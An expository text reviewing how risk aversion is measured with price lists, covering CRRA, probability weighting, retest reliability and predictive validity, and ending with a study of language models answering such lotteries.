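Cox and Sadiraj (2006), in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, work through a case. Suppose that a person whose utility depends on total wealth turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, and would do so at any wealth above $100. Winning $110 must then add no more utility than losing $100 takes away. The curve flattens as wealth grows, so each dollar of the gain is worth at least as much as a dollar at the top of the range, and each dollar of the loss is worth at most as much as a dollar at the bottom. Therefore

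110 × (value of a dollar at the top) ≤ 100 × (value of a dollar at the bottom).

The top and bottom are $210 apart, so every extra $210 of wealth cuts the value of a dollar by at least one eleventh. Measured by what a dollar is worth to this person now, the first $210 of any gain is worth at most $210, the next $210 at most 10/11 of that, and so on. The whole gain, however large, is therefore worth at most 210 × 11, or $2,310.

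Losses work the other way. Each $210 the person loses raises the value of a dollar by at least a tenth. A loss of $1,680, which is eight steps of $210, costs at least

210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ $2,402.

No gain can be worth this much, so the person would turn down an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars.

Cox and Sadiraj reply that the argument applies only if people think in terms of total wealth. Expected utility theory does not require prizes to be measured that way. If utility depends on the money won or lost in the gamble, then turning down the small bet at every level of wealth reveals only the same part of the same utility curve each time, so the argument cannot move along the curve in steps of $210. In their example, the utility of a gain of y dollars is y^0.9 if y is at least 1, and smaller gains and all losses lie on a straight line with slope 0.9.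 Someone with this utility function turns down the bet of $110 against $100 and would want about $149 to risk $100. They would risk $1,680 for a gain of $3,412, which is not an absurd choice.

Holt and Laury's data suggest that people do not add even recent winnings to the prizes on offer. Forty-six participants won $77 in the 20× task and then faced the small prizes again. Had they added the $77, row 5 would have been a choice between a lottery paying $79.00 or $78.60 and one paying $80.85 or $77.10, and anyone with an ordinary r would have chosen almost as if risk neutral. But 21 of them made the same number of safe choices as in their first small-prize task, 11 made more and 14 made fewer. We cannot infer from this how they would react to a large change in their wealth.

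Rabin's argument does not rule out an r calculated from the experiment's prizes, as long as that r describes only how people treat winnings. The same r in a model where x is lifetime wealth would predict almost no caution about a few dollars. A utility function for winnings alone also does not explain how richer and poorer people differ. Cox and Sadiraj show that another pattern of caution, in gambles that involve only gains, would have implausible consequences for every theory in which people value each extra dollar of gains less than the one before. They leave open whether people behave that way.

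### Curved utility or weighted probabilities?

Expected utility theory also assumes that people take probabilities at face value. In rank-dependent utility, a widely used alternative, a person gives the better prize a weight w(p) that may differ from its probability p, and gives the worse prize the remaining weight. A common formula for the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1−p)^γ]^(1/γ).

When γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Estimates of γ typically fall between 0.56 and 0.71, which means people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

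Anna and Ben face a row that offers $24 or Ruth's coin toss for $40 or $10. Anna has r = 0.5 and weights each outcome by its actual probability, so the toss is worth $22.50 to her. Ben's utility is linear in money (r = 0), but he has γ = 0.6. He gives the $40 a weight of about 0.42 and the $10 a weight of about 0.58, so the toss is worth about $22.50 to him too. Both accept the $24, and on any practical list they switch in the same row. A researcher who assumes expected utility will record an r of 0.5 for both.

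They behave differently when the odds change. Anna values a gamble with a 5 percent chance of $40, and otherwise $10, at about $11.03, below its average payoff of $11.50. Ben gives the 5 percent chance a weight of about 0.13, so he values the same gamble at about $14.02. Anna's r describes her choices in both cases, but Ben's recorded r implies that he is risk averse in the second case, when he is risk seeking.

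A single list cannot reveal how much of a person's caution comes from each source. If Ruth's certainty equivalent is $20, for example, her r depends on the weight she gives the $40:

| Weight on the $40 | r that makes the toss worth $20 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.42 | about 0.5 |
| 0.33 | 0 |

The Holt–Laury list has the same problem, as Drichoutis and Lusk explain in *What Can Multiple Price Lists Really Tell Us about Risk Preferences?* A person takes the safer lottery when

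w(p)/(1−w(p)) < [u(1.60) − u(0.10)] / [u(3.85) − u(2.00)].

The left side depends on how the person weights probabilities, and the right side on their utility curve. Someone like Ben makes five safe choices and appears slightly risk averse. The left side changes in each of the ten rows, while the right side stays the same because every row uses the same four sums of money. Drichoutis and Lusk conclude that the list is better suited to measuring probability weighting than the curvature of utility.

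Drichoutis and Lusk therefore built a second paired-lottery list that keeps the odds at 50–50 and varies the higher prize in each lottery. In the first row, the safer lottery pays $1.68 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $2.01 or $1.00. The higher prizes rise to $2.40 and $4.70 by the last row. Under expected utility and CRRA, switching in a given row implies the same r as switching in that row of the Holt–Laury list. They had 100 students in Greece complete both lists, at the original stakes and at five times those stakes. They excluded 16 students who failed a comprehension check, and estimated utility curvature and probability weighting together.

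| List | Stakes | r | Estimated weight on an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt–Laury | 1× | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Holt–Laury | 5× | −0.14 | 0.31 |
| Varying prizes | 1× | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Varying prizes | 5× | 0.23 | 0.37 |

Only the last r differs significantly from zero. On the Holt–Laury list, probability weighting explains all the apparent risk aversion. A researcher who assumed expected utility would have attributed the students' caution to the curvature of their utility function, which is almost linear according to these estimates.

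However, the estimates are too unstable to establish how people weight probabilities. At the original stakes, the same students underweight an even chance on one list and, if anything, overweight it on the other. Answers on the second list were also noisier, with students contradicting themselves about four times as often as on the Holt–Laury list. In the second list's early rows, the two lotteries' average payoffs differ by 13 cents or less.

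Drichoutis and Lusk then used the estimates to predict choices on a third list. Combining the weighting from the Holt–Laury list with the r from the other list gave the best statistical fit but hardly changed the share of correct predictions. At the higher stakes, the combination predicted 82.6 percent of choices correctly, compared with 83.1 percent for each list alone. The third list had Holt and Laury's prizes with different probabilities, so the test favoured models that include probability weighting.

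The r from one list therefore summarises how cautious a person was about that lottery, but it may not describe their utility curve. On a sure-payoff list, experimenters can reduce this problem by using a lottery that pays its better prize with a 30 percent chance. Most estimates put the weight of that chance close to 0.3, so probability weighting should affect the resulting r less than it would with a coin toss.

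### Testing risk aversion without a formula

Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, object to the CRRA formula itself. Suppose someone assigns utilities of 0, 0.60, 0.62 and 1 to $1, $16, $21 and $38.50, which are about ten times Holt and Laury's prizes. This person makes six safe choices, which implies an r of about 0.5 under CRRA. But their utility rises much faster between $21 and $38.50 than between $16 and $21, so they would give up a sure $21 for a lottery with the same average payoff that pays $38.50 with probability 2/9 and $16 otherwise. CRRA excludes such utility curves by assumption, and Goeree and García-Pola show that these curves are compatible with any number of safe choices.

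Their own test relies on the fact that a person whose utility curve flattens throughout never likes a change that spreads out a lottery's payoffs without raising the average. They showed 72 people six lotteries over these four prizes. For each lottery, people could keep it or exchange it for a version that replaced the $16 with a random draw between $1 and $21. In a separate choice, the alternative replaced the $21 with a random draw between $16 and $38.50. All versions of a lottery had the same average, apart from rounding.

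| Response to the two spreads | Shape of the utility curve, if expected utility holds | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects both | Flattens throughout | 29.6% |
| Rejects the low one, accepts the high one | Flattest in the middle | 36.3% |
| Accepts the low one, rejects the high one | Steepest in the middle | 19.2% |
| Accepts both | Steepens throughout | 14.8% |

Only the first row fits the economic definition of risk aversion. Yet 69.4 percent of the same people made five or more safe choices on a Holt–Laury list, a pattern that CRRA classifies as risk averse. Those who did so rejected both spreads no more often than the others. Goeree and García-Pola conclude that imposing CRRA raises the share of risk-averse choices from 30 percent to almost 70 percent, and that the Holt–Laury list is "unfit to measure risk aversion."

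That conclusion depends on two assumptions. One is that people's choices reveal their preferences with little error. A risk-averse person has to answer cautiously twice to count as risk averse in the new test, so mistakes reduce the number counted. Mistakes also cost little, because the lotteries being compared have the same average payoff. Someone with r = 0.5 values one of the lotteries at $10.51 and its spread-out version at $10.46, a difference of five cents. Random answers would put 25 percent of choices in the first row, close to the 29.6 percent observed, although the four shares together differ significantly from random choice.

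The other assumption is expected utility, which is necessary for inferring the shape of a utility curve from choices between lotteries. Under that theory, a person should respond in the same way to all six lotteries, but only two of the 72 people did. Goeree and García-Pola take this as evidence against expected utility. But if the theory is wrong, we can't infer the shape of people's utility curves from the shares in the table.

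Their theoretical point does not depend on the data. A switching point on one list is compatible with many utility curves, and the CRRA formula selects one of them. Even without the formula, five safe choices show that a person turned down the riskier lottery in row 5 despite its higher average payoff. On a sure-payoff list, accepting a sure amount below the lottery's average payoff reveals a positive risk premium for that lottery under any theory. We need the formula to predict what the person will choose when the prizes are different.

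### Asking for dollars or for probabilities

Even the risk premium may depend on the question. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that two options are hard to compare when each is better in some respect, as when one offers more money and the other a better chance. Someone who cannot tell where a lottery belongs among the sure amounts in a list tends to place it near the middle, and this tendency is stronger when the comparison is harder.

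Suppose a risk-neutral person values a 25 percent chance of $18. The right answer is $4.50, a quarter of the way up a list that runs from $0 to $18. If the difficulty moves the answer ten percentage points towards the middle of the list, they state $6.30 and appear risk seeking, with an r of about −0.32. Now suppose the list asks which chance of $18 is as good as a sure $4.50. The right answer is 25 percent, and the same shift moves it to 35 percent. The person now appears risk averse, with an r of about 0.24, because they demand a better chance before giving up the sure money. For probabilities above one half, the first list makes the person appear risk averse and the second makes them appear risk seeking.

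To test this, Shubatt and Yang randomly assigned 302 people to state either equivalent sure amounts or equivalent probabilities. Those who stated sure amounts showed the familiar pattern of seeking risk when the chance of winning was small and avoiding it when the chance was large. Those who stated probabilities were more risk averse than the first group at small chances and less risk averse at large ones. If stable probability weighting had caused the pattern, it should have been the same in both groups. People also reported being least sure of their valuations away from the ends of the scale, where the comparisons should be hardest.

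A second experiment compared valuations with direct choices. When choosing directly, most people preferred safer gambles, such as a 94 percent chance of $4.75, to long shots, such as a 19 percent chance of $23.50. They valued the long shots more highly when they stated values in dollars, but the safer gambles more highly when they stated values in probabilities, which agreed with their choices. They were 56 percent more uncertain about the long shots than about the safer gambles in the dollar task and 16 percent less uncertain in the probability task. Uncertainty therefore changed in the direction the theory predicts.

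Complexity is probably not the whole explanation. The villagers Vieider studied in India demanded clearly more than an even chance of winning before they would give up a sure amount. An even chance was in the middle of the list, so a pull towards the middle cannot explain why they demanded more. Vieider's reference-point explanation may account for some of the difference between the two questions.

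Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries in four ways. Both lotteries in a pair had the same average payoff. In one pair, for example, the riskier lottery paid $30 with a 2 percent chance and the safer one paid $3 with a 20 percent chance. The table shows which lottery most people valued more highly.

| What people stated | Chance of $30 in the riskier lottery: 2 or 4% | Chance of $30 in the riskier lottery: 16 or 18% |
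|---|---|---|
| An amount paid with a 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| An amount paid with a 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| A chance of $30 | Safer | Riskier |
| A chance of $40 | Safer | Safer |

A person with stable preferences should rank two lotteries the same way on every list. None of these lists used sure amounts, but the model behind the experiment also applies to lists that do. Shubatt and Yang include estimating risk aversion from certainty equivalents among the practices that complexity distorts.

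On a coin-toss list with the average payoff in the middle, such as the Innsbruck list, the pull makes a risk-averse person look less averse, but not risk-seeking, so the sign of r is more trustworthy than its size. Shubatt and Yang add that differences between valuations can still be informative if the comparisons are equally hard. By the same reasoning, if two groups find a list equally hard, researchers can compare the groups with more confidence than they can interpret either group's r.

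## Does the coefficient agree with other measures and predict behaviour?

Researchers usually measure r to use it elsewhere, for example to explain bids in an auction. This works only if r describes the person and not just their answers to one table. To check, researchers can measure the same person's r with a second task and see whether the two ranges overlap. They can also compare how the two tasks rank people by caution, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Another check is to give people the same list again later.

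Overlap and rank correlation can give opposite results. If a second task raises everyone's r by 2, the ordering stays the same and the rank correlation is 1, but few ranges overlap. People whose coefficients run from 0.1 to 0.9 all switch in the same row of the Innsbruck list, so their answers cannot correlate with anything, even if their preferences never change.

### Four tasks for the same students

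The Innsbruck list was one of four tasks that Holzmeister and Stefan gave their 198 students, in random order. Another was a Holt–Laury list with the original prizes multiplied by five. In the "bomb" task, a computer collected boxes from a grid of 100, one per second, until the student stopped it. Each box was worth €0.50, but one of the 100 hid a bomb, and a student who had collected that box earned nothing. The remaining task was a menu like Binswanger's, from which students picked one of six lotteries, ranging from a sure €9 to an even chance of €24 or nothing.

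| Task | Estimated r for the group | Rank correlation with the sure-payoff list |
|---|---|---|
| Sure-payoff list | 0.84 | – |
| Bomb task | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Holt–Laury list | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Menu of six lotteries | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The estimates of r differ significantly from one another, except those from the bomb task and the Holt–Laury list. All the correlations are significantly above zero but low. Those among the other three tasks are slightly higher, between 0.34 and 0.37.

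The four tasks make six pairs, and a student's ranges for r overlapped in 2.8 of them on average. Holzmeister and Stefan simulated what this number would be under different assumptions. If people were equally likely to choose every option, the ranges would overlap in 1.3 pairs. If each person had a fairly steady r with moderate noise, they would overlap in more than 2.8. The simulation that came closest to 2.8 drew each of the four answers independently from all the students' answers to that task, as if four different people had done the tasks.

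The positive correlations suggest that the students had some lasting attitude to risk, since independent draws would not produce them. Independent draws would still overlap often, because most students were moderately risk averse.

The arithmetic of the tasks also causes some of the disagreement. Under CRRA, a person with an r below 1 does best by collecting about 100(1−r)/(2−r) boxes in the bomb task, which is 50 boxes for r = 0 and 33 for r = 0.5. No choice in this task can imply an r above 1, and the same is true of a list with a zero prize. A student who first accepts €8.75 on the sure-payoff list has an implied r of at least 0.93, so the two tasks give overlapping ranges only if the student stops the computer after six boxes or fewer.

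After each task, students rated how risky their choice was, from 1 to 7. The average ratings closely tracked the estimates of r in the opposite direction, with students reporting more risk where r was lower. When a student rated a choice one point above their own average, the estimated r was lower by about 0.13. Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that students took different risks deliberately, so it is a mistake to call their behaviour inconsistent. The ratings show that students could recognise the risk in their choices. But they gave each rating with the finished choice in front of them, so a student who had misjudged a task might have noticed the risk only then.

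Poor understanding does not seem to explain the variation. Students with better numeracy were no more stable across the tasks (a correlation of 0.03), nor were those who made smaller errors on the comprehension questions.

### Different people, one task each

When the same people do several tasks, an early one may influence a later one. Crosetto and Filippin (2015), in *A theoretical and experimental appraisal of four risk elicitation methods*, avoided this by giving each of 350 students in Jena only one of four tasks. None of the four was a sure-payoff list, but three resembled the other Innsbruck tasks. In the fourth, an investment task, students divided €4 between a safe account and an investment that was equally likely to return two and a half times the amount invested or nothing.

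Crosetto and Filippin also simulated 100,000 people who made no mistakes and had a median r of 0.20, to see how much the design of the tasks alone would distort the result. The table gives their results as r, converted from the utility function exponent they report.

| Task | Students | Median r, students | Median r, simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt–Laury list | 88 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Menu of five lotteries | 88 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
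| Investment task | 86 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Bomb task | 88 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The simulated medians differ by less than 0.1, while the students' medians differ by almost 0.7. Adding noise to the simulation and making a tenth of the answers purely random barely changes its medians. The four groups of students rated their general willingness to take risks about equally, so the gap in their medians probably comes from the tasks rather than from differences between the groups.

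The median r on the Holt–Laury list, 0.55, predicts an investment of about €1.20 out of the €4, but the median student in the investment task put in €2.50.

The gender difference also varied by task. In the investment task, men invested 73 percent of their money and women 56 percent, and men also chose riskier lotteries from the menu. Men and women did not differ significantly on the Holt–Laury list or in the bomb task. Crosetto and Filippin suspect that a prominent sure option makes the difference appear, because the investment task and the menu each have one. In companion experiments, adding a sure option to the other two tasks produced a gender difference, but removing it from the menu did not eliminate the difference. The sure option alone also cannot explain the level of r, since the two tasks that offer it gave the lowest and the highest medians.

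### The same list twice

Low agreement between tasks is less surprising if people choose inconsistently when they repeat the same task. *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) reports on another experiment in which participants did the bomb task five times. The correlations between rounds averaged 0.35, about as high as those between different tasks in Innsbruck. Only about 30 percent of the participants kept their choices within a range of ten boxes.

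Csermely and Rabas ran the most detailed retest of price lists. Their 96 participants in Vienna completed nine lists in random order, all designed so that switching in a given row implied the same range of r. Each participant then repeated three of the nine lists, chosen at random by the computer, without being told they were repeats. The average change between the two attempts is measured in rows, and each list had nine possible answers.

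| What changes from row to row | Rank correlation, first and second answers | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| **One option is a sure amount** | | |
| The sure amount | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| The probability of the higher prize | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| The higher prize | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| The lower prize | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Both prizes | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| **Both options are lotteries** | | |
| The probability of the higher prizes (Holt–Laury) | 0.23 | 1.3 |
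| The higher prize | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| The lower prize | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Probabilities and prizes | 0.19 | 1.9 |

The sure-payoff list kept people in much the same order across the two rounds, although its overall distribution of answers shifted significantly. Csermely and Rabas judge the paired-lottery list with a changing higher prize the most stable, because it did well on every criterion. Drichoutis and Lusk's students often contradicted themselves on a list of this kind, but Csermely and Rabas's participants could not, because they were allowed only one switch.

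These rankings of the lists are uncertain because only about 32 people repeated each one. A correlation of 0.51 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.7, and a correlation of 0.23 has one from about −0.1 to 0.5. Csermely and Rabas also cite work over longer periods by Andersen and colleagues, who retested people on a Holt–Laury list within 17 months. Individual answers varied, but people did not generally become more or less risk averse.

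The retest figures put a limit on how well two lists can agree. If errors in the two lists are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the correlations of each list with its own repeat. With the Vienna figures of 0.51 for the sure-payoff list and 0.23 for the Holt–Laury list, the square root is 0.34. Two such lists would therefore correlate at only 0.34 even if they measured exactly the same trait. Holzmeister and Stefan observed 0.24, which would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.7. That number is very rough, because it combines two experiments and rests on small retest groups, but it shows that a low correlation can hide a good deal of common ground.

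The same noise weakens r as a control variable. If half the variation in measured r is random error, a simple regression will show only half the true effect of risk aversion on behaviour. A researcher who finds that two groups bid differently "after controlling for risk aversion" has removed only part of its influence.

In Vienna, the distributions of answers differed widely between the nine lists, so noise does not explain all of the results. Other things equal, lists with a sure option gave an r about 0.5 lower than lists of paired lotteries. In Innsbruck, however, the sure-payoff list gave the highest r of the four tasks, so no fixed correction can convert results from one kind of list to another. Only 11 percent of the rank correlations between measures were significant under Csermely and Rabas's strict threshold, and none of those involved the Holt–Laury list.

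### Asking many more questions

If random error were the main problem, asking each person many questions should solve it. Zhou and Hey (2017), in *Context matters*, tried this with 96 people. Each person completed 48 price lists, some with sure payoffs, and made 80 choices between two lotteries, shown one pair at a time. They also used a slider to state, in effect, a certainty equivalent in 54 valuation problems, and divided tokens between two possible outcomes in 81 allocation problems. Zhou and Hey estimated r for each person and each method, and left out 20 people for whom at least one estimate failed, usually because the answers looked random, risk neutral or risk seeking.

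| Method | Median r | Correlation with r from the price lists |
|---|---|---|
| Price lists | 0.17 | – |
| Valuations | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Separate choices | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Allocations | 1.05 | 0.42 |

People pick one of two options in both price lists and separate choices, but a person's r in one is almost unrelated to their r in the other. Estimates from price lists agreed much better with those from valuations, which supports O'Donoghue and colleagues' decision to count a price list as a way of stating a value. People also looked more cautious in separate choices than in lists, as they did when Freeman and Mayraz compared a single row with a whole list.

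The estimates of r depended less on the economic theory than on the method used to elicit them. When Zhou and Hey added probability weighting to the CRRA model, the new estimates had correlations between 0.77 and 0.92 with the old ones from the same method. They advise researchers to estimate r from the decisions they want to explain, such as the bids in an auction experiment, rather than take it from another task. This avoids the mismatch between tasks, but an r fitted to the bids will also reflect anything else that makes people bid high, such as regret at losing, so it is not independent evidence that risk aversion causes the high bids.

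### Predicting other choices in the laboratory

Csermely and Rabas used r from their lists to predict other decisions. Participants invested part of €10 in an asset that returned either 2.5 times the money or nothing. In a second version, the asset returned either 1.5 times the money or nothing. Participants also bid up to €20 for a €20 prize in an auction against a computer, whose bid was equally likely to be any amount up to €20.

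For the first investment, CRRA predicts that a person with an r of 0.5 invests €3.33 and a person with an r of 1 invests €1.67. Five of the nine lists explained a small part of the variation in these investments, but the sure-payoff list and the Holt–Laury list did not. Two unpaid questions about how willing people were to take risks, in general and in financial matters, did as well as many of the lists. No list significantly predicted auction bids in a regression, although in theory bids depend directly on r.

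The best predictor was again the paired-lottery list with a changing higher prize. Its predictions missed by an average of €1.75 across the three games, with auction errors counted at half. Csermely and Rabas recommend it over the Holt–Laury list. But with nine lists and three games, some list was bound to come out ahead by luck, and 96 people are too few to show which is best.

The unpaid questions do not measure quite the same thing as the paid tasks. In Jena, students' self-rated willingness to take risks had a correlation of 0.30 with their choice from the menu, 0.23 with the Holt–Laury list, 0.13 with the investment and 0.03 with the bomb task. People who call themselves risk takers may be thinking of riding motorcycles or changing careers rather than a lottery over a few euros.

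### Cognitive ability

The German adults who completed Dohmen and colleagues' sure-payoff list also took two short cognitive tests, matching symbols to digits against the clock and naming as many animals as they could in 90 seconds. People with higher scores were willing to take more risk, even after Dohmen and colleagues controlled for factors including education and income. If the relationship is genuine, differences in risk taking could explain part of why cognitive ability is associated with success in the labour market.

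Andersson and colleagues objected that people with lower scores may make more mistakes, which some lists turn into apparent risk aversion. Whether this explains the German result depends on the kind of mistake. People who switched at a random row of the German list would have an average certainty equivalent of about €95, above the sample median of €80, so they would not have looked unusually cautious. But the interviewers worked up from €0 and stopped at the first sure amount a participant accepted. If a participant really prefers the lottery up to €80 and the money from €90, but gives the wrong answer in 5 percent of rows, the interviewer will on average record a first acceptance at about €74 instead of €90. This is because a mistake in any of the eight rows from €10 to €80 ends the questions too early, while a mistake at €90 usually adds only one more row. A modest difference in error rates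 could therefore produce a link between cognitive ability and measured risk aversion.

In a 2018 review, Dohmen and colleagues answered that cognitive ability is also associated with risk taking in self-reports and in behaviour outside experiments. The layout of a price list plays no part in either, so list errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Dohmen and colleagues added that more able people tend to take favourable risks and avoid harmful ones, which suggests that part of the link reflects skill in recognising a good gamble. The coefficient r cannot separate this skill from a liking for risk.

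Csermely and Rabas limited the problem by placing the risk-neutral row near the middle and reversing the lists at random. They found no relationship between r and scores on a test of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. But their participants probably varied much less in ability than a representative sample of adults, so a real relationship would have been harder to detect.

### Risk taking outside the laboratory

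In the best-known study with positive results, Anderson and Mellor gave a Holt–Laury list to a large sample of adults and found that more risk-averse people were less likely to smoke, drink heavily or be overweight. These are associations, and smoking depends on patience and habit as well as attitudes to risk. Still, a shared laboratory setting cannot easily explain the result, because the behaviour took place outside the laboratory.

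In a representative panel of the Dutch population, Charness and colleagues found that several laboratory measures of risk attitude were related to financial decisions in an experiment, but not to the participants' actual financial, health and employment decisions. Together with the weak predictions in Vienna, this suggests that r from a price list is at best a weak predictor of what one person will do in ordinary life. A weak relationship may still be useful for comparing thousands of people.

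### Price lists answered by language models

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine large language models similar choices in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. In the main tests they sent each row as a separate request, so that a model had no access to the other rows, and they varied which option came first. One gamble offered an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Most of the models switched to the sure amount when it was close to 10 tokens, as a risk-neutral person would. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, especially when the prompt said the tokens belonged to a human, in which case its certainty equivalent was about 8 tokens. Showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately also changed its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens, but did not change those of three other leading models.

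The models' r was not constant either. As the average payoff of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5's risk premium grew from 10 to 24 percent of that average, which corresponds to an increase in r from about 0.7 to 1.9. This resembles human behaviour with real money, but the models' payoffs were imaginary, and Holt and Laury's participants hardly reacted to large imaginary prizes. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that the models have the same preferences as people.

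Nobody paid the models for any row, and random-row payment gives a reason to answer truthfully only to someone who cares about the payoff. Without that incentive, a switching point records how a model responds to a certain kind of prompt. A model may give a risk-neutral answer just because it calculated an average, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that the newer models' written explanations more often went straight to the numbers. They warn that answers to such lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.
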